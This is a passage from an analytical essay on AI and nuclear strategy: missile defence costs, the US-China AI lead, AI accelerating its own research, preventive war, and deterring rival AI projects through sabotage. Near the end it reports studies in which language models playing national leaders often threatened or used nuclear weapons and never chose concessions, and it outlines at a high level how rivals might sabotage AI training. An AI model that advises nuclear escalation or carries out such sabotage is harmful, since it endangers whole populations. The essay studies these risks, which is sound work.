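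Russia has a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for the same purpose. Winter-Levy says it is designed to retaliate automatically, while Pimpale says it would pass authority to officers in a bunker. In either case, killing the leadership would not reliably prevent retaliation. Fearon adds that the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the command system recovered.

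### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defence could let an attacker shoot down some of the missiles that its first strike failed to destroy. Pimpale says the United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory against intercontinental missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting one. If interceptors fail independently, firing four at each incoming missile would give about a 96 percent chance of stopping it. The United States could do this for up to 11 missiles, with a 63 percent chance of stopping all 11.

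If the attacker could also fire four interceptors at every missile that survived its strike on the 100 launchers, its chance of escaping retaliation would rise from 0.6 percent to about 81 percent. This assumes a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher and one warhead on each missile. Pimpale therefore considers missile defence essential to the plan. But if one submarine with 200 warheads also escaped the strike, the attacker would need another 800 interceptors, and about eight warheads would still be likely to get through.

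AI could help defenders predict a missile's path, tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. Telling warheads from decoys is the hardest of these tasks. In the vacuum of space, a light balloon travels as fast as a heavy warhead, so a missile can release many cheap objects that look alike to radar. A rival can also disguise its missile tests to give the defender's AI misleading data. Winter-Levy mentions that the United States might spend $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

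A country that no longer trusted its missiles could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. It could reach only targets near the coast and might take days to arrive, but retaliation does not have to be quick.

Smuggling bombs into a rival's cities in advance is a less convincing answer. The risk of discovery would grow with every bomb, and a government would have to trust a few agents abroad with its most dangerous weapons. It would also have to convince the rival that the bombs existed without revealing where they were. Still, an attacker that could stop every missile could not rule out smuggled bombs.

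### Whether cost is the real barrier

Pimpale lists six things an attacker would have to do at once: prevent a launch on warning, destroy the submarines, the mobile launchers and the silos, stop the surviving missiles, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He thinks the barrier is the cost of doing all this, which he expects AI to cut tenfold for the leading country by the mid-2030s.

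His measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of stopping it. In his example, a $10 million interceptor has to stop a $1 million missile. A tenfold cut in the interceptor's cost would only make it as expensive as the missile. To be ten times cheaper than the missile, it would have to cost $100,000.

But a rich country might not need a favourable ratio. Pimpale's plan includes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which would cost $1 trillion at $10 million each, or $100 billion if the price fell tenfold. The United States, which spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence, could afford that over several years. His case for building a first system is therefore stronger than his missile example suggests.

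A rival could respond to interceptors in low orbit by adding missiles, and countering them could cost the attacker far more than they cost the rival. The interceptors keep moving around the Earth, so only a few are near a launch site at any moment. If one in 100 is close enough, the attacker would have to put another 100 in orbit to have one more available against each missile added at that site. At $1 million per interceptor, the attacker would spend $100 million to counter a $1 million missile. Even at $100,000 per interceptor, it would spend $10 million.

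Ground-based interceptors avoid this problem, but they usually meet the missile after it has released its decoys. If a missile released nine decoys that looked exactly like its warhead, the defender would need at least ten interceptors, which at $100,000 each would cost $1 million, the same as the missile. AI that could reliably identify the real warhead would restore the defender's tenfold cost advantage, so the economics of missile defence may depend more on recognising decoys than on making interceptors cheaper.

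Lower costs would not remove the other barriers either. If Sanchez is right, physics as well as money limits how well satellites could track submarines. Cheap interceptors would allow far more tests, which would help, but the tests could use only copies of the enemy's decoys. Nobody could rehearse the whole attack. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

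Pimpale expects the leader in AI to take two to five years to build what it needs, and thinks the leader would get around its rival's countermeasures faster than the rival could devise new ones. That speed is an advantage, but the rival does not have to match every system. It can build tunnels, decoys and extra missiles, and it only has to leave the attacker unsure that the strike would work.

### What a rival might not notice

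A rival would almost certainly notice 100,000 interceptors going into orbit. Pimpale considers two options for the leader. It could build openly and hope that the rival gave in without a war, but the rival would know what to prepare for. Or it could disguise the purpose of its satellites and attack by surprise, but it would have to keep a huge programme secret for years.

Better software is much easier to hide. Winter-Levy warns that if the United States used AI to analyse data it already collected, other states might not know that it had become better at finding their weapons. They would then have no reason to add decoys or move their launchers more often.

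During the Cold War, the Soviet Union was more vulnerable than it realised for over a decade. *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, from CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, describes how American forces trailed Soviet nuclear submarines from the early 1960s to the late 1970s. A spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, told the Soviet Union how easily the Americans could hear its submarines, and the Soviet Union then made them quieter.

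According to Winter-Levy, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal, even when it could track many Soviet submarines. It would also have had to destroy the missiles on land, and it had no defence that could stop a large number of surviving missiles. An AI breakthrough in submarine tracking alone would leave an attacker with the same two problems.

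## How long a lead in AI would last

Pimpale thinks the leader in AI would need two to five years to build the weapons for a disarming strike. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by less than a year. If that gap stayed the same, China would match the AI the United States had when it started building long before the weapons were finished. A lead of a few months therefore gives little advantage unless better AI speeds up research on the next generation and so widens the lead, or the leader can build usable weapons within those months.

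How long a military advantage lasts depends on three intervals:

- how far the follower's AI models trail the leader's
- how long the leader takes to turn an invention into weapons its forces can use
- how long rivals take to copy those weapons

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, American companies built every model that led the index. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

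Estimates of how far China trailed the US in AI in 2026 vary. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so on Epoch's index China was at most about four months behind. CAISI (2026) judged that one of them, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. CAISI's estimate of the gap may be higher partly because it used some unpublished tests, which developers cannot train their models to pass.

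Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has almost disappeared. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the difference at 2.7 percent. China could still be months behind, because a small difference in scores can take months to close. Scores also bunch together once a test becomes too easy, and Stanford warns that test designers are struggling to keep up with the models.

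The gap also depends on the skill. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a screen. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the result. A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was much weaker at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It never gained full control of a target program in 41 attempts, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The United States was therefore further ahead in hacking, a skill that matters to armed forces, than in front-end coding.

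These comparisons cover released models. The leading companies have stronger unreleased models, so the comparisons may not accurately measure how far ahead a government with access to those models would be.

### Distillation, theft and chips

Chinese companies keep up partly by distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The Decoder reports that an American government adviser has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

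A follower that depends on distillation can stay close behind but would find it hard to overtake. In their December 2026 essay *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what China achieves with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If the American contribution is large, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the lead would shrink less than estimates of the gap in months imply.

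American limits on chip exports could lengthen the lead. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

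Theft could quickly end a lead. Aschenbrenner warned in *Situational Awareness* that China might steal the weights of an AI able to do AI research. China could then run that AI with fewer safety precautions and reach superintelligence first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites other researchers who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

A thief would still need chips to run the stolen model, and by Parrack's measure the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. It could therefore run about nine copies of the model for every one in China. Aschenbrenner thought China might overcome this shortage within a few years. He estimated in 2024 that a Huawei chip offered a third to a half of the performance per dollar of an equivalent chip from the American company Nvidia, though he did not know how many China could make.

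China's lag in computing could be much longer than its lag in models. If its computing power doubled every year, China would need a little over three years to reach the present American level. If AI research comes to depend mainly on how many AI systems a country can run as researchers, China's lag in models could grow towards its lag in computing.

Nobody knows how strong that link is. Pruet and colleagues say one of the main open questions is whether a country with ten times as much computing power would make discoveries decisively faster. They add that total capacity may be a poor guide in an emergency, because a government that can quickly redirect its computers to military work might do better than one with more computers scattered among private companies.

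### Whether the lead compounds

If China follows the same path as the United States seven months later, the gap stays at seven months however fast both advance. But if progress doubles in speed, those seven months contain twice as much improvement, so a lead can become more valuable without becoming longer. It becomes longer only if the follower cannot reproduce the leader's acceleration, for instance because it has too few chips.

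Epoch's figures fit the idea that a month's lead now matters more than it used to. The four-month gap between open and closed models in 2026 was about 8 points on Epoch's index. OpenAI's models gained about 26 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. At that pace, they would gain about 3 points in four months.

Whether a lead compounds depends mainly on how much AI speeds up AI research. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to measure this. Its researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). On that estimate, the pace would have risen by about 20 percent without AI.

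METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, because outsiders examined Anthropic's internal performance data. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The assessment discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other researchers cannot check it.

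AI can speed up one part of research much more than research as a whole. METR (2026) discusses a simple economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas model, that shows how other work limits the gain. If coding and all other work matter equally, the value of the research is the square root of code output times the square root of other output. Tripling code output alone then multiplies the value by only about 1.7.

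A pace that has doubled will not necessarily keep rising, though METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation is based on a single company's recent record, mostly on tasks with clear answers, and the trend may not hold for open-ended work, such as deciding which new ideas to try.

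### From inventions to weapons

Pruet and colleagues note that AI has so far advanced fastest on problems with clear right and wrong answers. Mathematics suits it especially well because software can check a formal proof, so agents can try thousands of approaches and easily discard the failures. But engineers have to build and fly a missile to find out whether it works.

There is less evidence about AI's effect on the physical sciences. Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of it and a wide range of expectations. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that AI could even slow science, because researchers may keep using wrong theories if AI can make good predictions from them.

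After a discovery, a government still has to design, test, buy and build the weapon. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first American squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Wartime urgency can greatly shorten this process. The United States dropped the atomic bomb less than three years after scientists produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in December 1942. In Ukraine, where the weapons are cheap and simple, both armies change their drones within weeks.

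Cyberweapons are the clearest case where a lead of months might matter, because they need no factory and attackers can do much of the testing on their own computers. But the advantage may be short, since the victim can repair the flaw once it discovers the attack. The British and American test of Kimi K3 had no active defenders, so it provides little evidence of how well any model would do against an alert opponent.

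### How long rivals take to copy

Rivals have taken very different amounts of time to copy weapons. The Soviet Union tested a full hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the United States. It deployed missiles with several independently aimed warheads about five years after the Americans did. China's first stealth fighter entered service in 2017, 34 years after the first American stealth aircraft.

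Soviet spies obtained details of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the American monopoly still lasted four years, partly because the Soviet Union first had to produce the plutonium. A country that stole the design of an AI-invented weapon might likewise lack the materials or factories to build it.

AI could make technical secrets harder to keep. Pruet and colleagues give the example of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered it and kept it secret, but academics found it independently a few years later. A good enough AI might likewise rediscover a weapon's principles without spying.

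Rivals may not need to copy the leader's military AI if they can defeat it. Weisiger expects a military AGI, especially a new one, to have blind spots that a determined opponent could find and exploit. The leader would then have to fix these blind spots while its lead was running out.

### What a one-year lead would be worth

Faster manufacturing can offset a rival's lead in AI. Suppose American AI designs a new weapon that takes the United States 36 months to build, and Chinese AI produces the same design seven months later. If China also needs 36 months to build it, the United States has the weapon to itself for seven months. If China needs only 24 months, it gets the weapon five months before the United States. But if Chinese AI cannot produce the design, and China needs four years to copy the weapon after seeing the finished version, the American monopoly lasts four years.

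The faster technology advances, the larger the technological gap in a one-year lead. If AI made all of weapons development ten times faster, a one-year lead would equal ten years of progress at the normal speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse as writing that a century of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down.

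Factories and testing would limit the speedup. Suppose they make up a quarter of the work in a year of ordinary progress, and AI makes only the other three quarters ten times faster. That year of progress would then take 0.75 ÷ 10 + 0.25, or 0.325 years, so a one-year lead would amount to about three years of ordinary progress. The table gives the result for other shares.

| Share of work in testing and manufacture | Only research is ten times faster | Testing and manufacture are also twice as fast |
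|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 3.3 |

Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War requires a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. Even if AI cut research time to zero, testing and manufacture could still take as long as before. In that case, a one-year lead in AI could be worth 20 years only if testing and manufacture had taken up 5 percent or less of the total time.

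Present conditions are much further from his scenario. METR found a twofold speed-up for AI models. If three-quarters of weapons research sped up by that much and the rest did not speed up, a seven-month lead would be worth about 11 months of ordinary progress.

The calculation may understate the leader's advantage, because it assumes that a country builds each generation of weapons before starting on the next. A country with ten years' worth of new designs could skip most of them and build only the last. That would save a lot of time, but engineers learn from the weapons they test, so each generation they skipped would make the final one more likely to fail.

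Even a compounding lead would shrink once the leader ran into a limit, such as a shortage of chips or a lack of useful discoveries left to make. A follower seven months behind on the same path would reach that limit seven months later. The leader's only remaining advantage would then be what it had built or done with its lead.

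## Whether a race for AI makes war between nuclear powers more likely

A lead in AI might shrink before its owner could use it, but a rival cannot count on that. A government that expects to be much weaker in a few years may attack while it is still strong. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes preventive war as going to war because fighting now looks more promising than fighting later.

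### Why a weakening state might attack

The two states could avoid such a war if the rising one could credibly promise to behave well after pulling ahead, but nothing would hold it to the promise once it was strong enough to break it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider preventive war especially plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its adversaries.

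Suppose, with invented numbers, that states A and B dispute something worth 1 in total. A expects B's AI to make B so strong that A will end up with only 0.1. If A fights now, it can expect a lasting share of 0.5 but will lose 0.2 in the war, which leaves 0.3. A therefore does better by attacking. If B lost the same amount in the war, it would also end up with 0.3, so both would prefer to war a permanent deal that gave A 0.4 and B 0.6. A has no reason to trust such a deal, because B could later take the rest.

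Nuclear weapons reverse the result. If a nuclear war would reduce A's payoff by another 10, even a 2 percent chance of one lowers the value of attacking from 0.3 to 0.1, which is no better than waiting. But leaders who feared for their state's survival might put the value of waiting at minus 1, and would then accept up to a 13 percent risk of nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the Cuban missile crisis as a case in which the United States risked nuclear war, and suggests that a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

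Attacking also makes sense only if A's leaders are fairly sure that B will pull ahead. If they see an even chance that B won't pull ahead and A will keep its 0.5, waiting is worth 0.3 on average. A then gains nothing by attacking, even without nuclear weapons.

Pruet and colleagues contrast gradual and abrupt gains in AI in their OpenAI paper, which helps show when the incentive for war appears. If A's share fell evenly from 0.5 to 0.1 over 40 years, it would average 0.3, as much as A would get from war. A would also have decades to catch up or find that B had stalled. If the same fall took one year, A would have to decide almost at once whether to go to war.

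An abrupt gain gives a rival a reason to attack only if the rival sees it coming. Delaney's paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, argues that China would probably notice an American surge that took months or years. A faster jump might take China by surprise, and slower progress might never give the United States a decisive advantage. The most dangerous pace may therefore be one fast enough to frighten a rival but slow enough to leave it time to act.

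Governments have considered preventive attacks on nuclear programmes more often than they have carried them out. The countries they did attack, such as Iraq, Syria and Iran, had no nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States both have them. According to *Triple Risk*, it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

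China might not want to stop an American project. Mueller suggests that it could let the United States reach AGI first, steal what it could, and try to make better use of the technology. In that case, an attack would destroy research that China hoped to copy. But a state that already had AGI might attack to keep others from getting it. A race could also make an existing dispute more dangerous, especially the one over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

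### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of preventive action could itself keep the peace. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, and it works roughly like this:

1. A state considers a project that could give it sole control of a superintelligence.
2. Its rivals expect to be in danger whether the project succeeds or its makers lose control of the AI.
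3. The rivals spy on the project and threaten to sabotage it. They might bribe insiders to tamper with the training data or hack the computers so that training goes badly. If that failed, they could openly attack the cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at the data centres.
4. The state foresees the sabotage and holds back.
5. If every major power is equally exposed, none of them can make a successful bid for dominance.

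Hendrycks and colleagues believe this already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, but they hope it will postpone superintelligence and give states a reason to accept inspections.

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, but the conditions that make nuclear deterrence work are harder to meet with AI.

| Condition | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
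|---|---|---|
| Visible threshold | A large nuclear attack is unmistakable | AI improves by degrees, and much of the work is secret |
| Reliable response | Surviving missiles can devastate the attacker | Sabotage might fail, or delay a project by only a few months |
| Limited escalation | Neither side has to use force unless the other attacks | A rival has to use force first and hope that the response is mild |

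Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate if attacked and then only has to wait. Stopping a rival's AI project means interrupting work that is already under way. That is closer to what Thomas Schelling called compellence, which is using threats to make an opponent change what it is doing, and it fails more often than deterrence.

### Whether threats of sabotage would work

Delaney points out that a country could expand its computing power and training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. One answer is that a vague threat can still deter. For example, Russia does not know exactly which actions by its aircraft would lead a NATO country to shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never fire.

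Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to let inspectors tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. AI might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a data centre was following the rules, without revealing the centre's secrets. Clearer rules would help, but they weaken one of the proposal's main attractions, that deterrence could work without long treaty negotiations.

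The paper is more convincing on how exposed data centres are. No defence can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would, by the paper's estimate, take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also reach the site during construction. Critics answer that a determined government might accept the expense or spread its AI training over many sites.

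Even successful sabotage may achieve little. Delaney counts an attack as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months, about the length of the whole American lead on recent estimates, so the attacker might have to strike repeatedly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, but the comparison is less reassuring than they intend, because neither Stuxnet nor the later bombing settled the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme.

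Iran also shows that sabotage can lead to war, although its attackers did not have to fear nuclear retaliation. Two nuclear powers would probably be more careful with each other. But if China were too afraid of escalation to attack American data centres, the United States would have less reason to believe its threats. Defenders of the idea reply that China could begin with cyberattacks, which would show that it was serious and leave time to negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

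Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it will act and cause a delay of at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These figures are personal judgments, and they are not fully independent, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to retaliate.

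Mueller groups ways to prevent an attack on AI projects into three types: protecting the projects, threatening retaliation, and giving rivals reasons not to attack, such as shared technology. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose heavy protection because a fortified data centre could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. They compare such protection to missile defence, which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted by treaty in 1972. But they also want companies to guard their models against terrorists, and better security against thieves would make it harder for a rival government to spy on or sabotage a project.

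### Ambiguity, speed or mistaken belief

Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and Mueller disagree about what would make a race dangerous. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. Between 1945 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles, so governments may assume the worst. Kreps would therefore prefer fast development, provided rivals could follow each other's progress through published test results and signs such as how much computing power each used. She also hopes AGI could help governments foresee how an opponent would react in a crisis.

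Brundage thinks speed is itself the problem. Competition encourages companies to cut corners. In 2023 some held back new models for many months, but by 2025, when he wrote, outside testing often lasted only days or weeks. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other before people understand what is happening. He compares this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market. Cold War leaders had years to learn to live with nuclear weapons, while AI could change the strategic situation within weeks.

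Mueller thinks the pace of AI matters less than what leaders believe about it, since a mistaken belief could provoke a needless attack or lead a government to ignore a real danger.

Mueller and Brundage disagree most directly about accidents. Mueller assumes that wars do not start by accident and considers the historical evidence for this strong. But people gave the orders in those wars, so the evidence is a weak guide to weapons that respond to each other automatically. A government could avoid much of the danger Brundage describes by keeping people in charge of decisions to attack. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

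Kreps's argument depends on openness, but AI has so far advanced quickly without much of it. The leading companies keep their strongest models to themselves, and outsiders disagree about how far behind China is. Such speed and secrecy together should worry both Kreps and Brundage, and could easily lead to the mistaken beliefs that concern Mueller.

Beliefs may even determine whether states race at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual case for racing with a simple game. Each of two states gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state is better off racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3.

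The two authors think this picture leaves out much of the danger. Suppose racing also risked war or losing control of the AI, and this risk lowered a racing state's result by 1.5. A state that raced alone would then get 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if both held back. But if its rival raced, it would get 0.5 by racing too and 0 by holding back. Each government would therefore race only if it expected the other to. *Triple Risk* concludes that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so Americans who assume it is could help start the race they fear.

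### Threats that a machine would carry out

A state falling behind might also try to make its nuclear threats more frightening by letting a computer carry them out. The idea comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other must swerve or crash.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with experiments about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia. In the first, 800 British citizens read a vague Russian warning not to defend Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft. They then read one of two explicit threats to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used them. In one version President Putin would make the final decision, and in the other an AI system would launch the attack automatically.

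After the vague warning, 35 percent of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored it. After an explicit threat, 56 percent did, and support for defying Russia fell from 54 to 45 percent. Automation strengthened the effect. When a computer rather than Putin would decide, respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher and thought an accidental launch more likely. The share who strongly opposed defying the threat was also higher, at 20 percent compared with 11 percent.

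A second experiment, with about 1,060 citizens, left out a sentence stressing that the computer would have the final say. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but it no longer made them clearly more willing to give in.

In the third experiment, 117 members of parliament put the chance of nuclear use at 34 percent on average after the vague warning and about 39 percent after either explicit threat. Automation therefore did not make the threat more believable to them, but support for defying the automated threat was about 9 points lower. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not reason with the decision-maker, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify.

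These results give a government some reason to automate its threats, but the threat in the experiments was unusually convincing because respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have to prove this to an enemy, and might have to reveal how the system worked. It would also lose much of its ability to back down if the enemy mistook the threat for a bluff and defied it.

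### AI models in simulated crises

AI could also affect a crisis through the advice it gives. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both players announced their intentions and then secretly chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident or an unauthorised attack.

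Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95 percent of the games. The use of tactical nuclear weapons was less common, but still very frequent by historical standards. Claude used them in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases happened when the accident rule escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

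GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This difference fits the logic of preventive war, because a player who is sure to lose on a fixed turn resembles a state that faces an abrupt loss of power. But the games with deadlines also had different crisis scenarios, which may explain part of the difference.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested more models on single decisions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

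In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers. ERNIE had the lowest rate and GLM the highest; both are Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Telling a model that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

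GPT-5.2 took part in both studies but used nuclear weapons far more often in Payne's. One reason is that Payne measured use per game, and each game gave a player many chances. A player with a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each of 16 turns, about the average game length, would use one in about 28 percent of games. That is still less than half of GPT-5.2's rate, so playing against a hostile opponent in a game that someone had to win probably contributed too.

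People also use nuclear weapons more readily in simulations than leaders have in real life. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games played by military officers, officials and academics. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups that had found a way to hack their opponent's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack. Payne's players never made the kind of concessions that ended the Cuban missile crisis. Players in a game do not have families in the target cities, so the results from models and from people are not good estimates of how often governments would go to war.

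Simulations are more useful for showing what advice a government might get from an AI model. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked only once might mistake a chance result for a firm recommendation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released much more capable models, which may behave differently.

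Neither study shows whether leaders would follow such advice. A better test would compare officials' decisions in the same crisis with and without an AI adviser. Jensen and colleagues recommend studying people and models together in this way. They also recommend collecting experts' answers to their scenarios, since they had none to compare with the models' answers.
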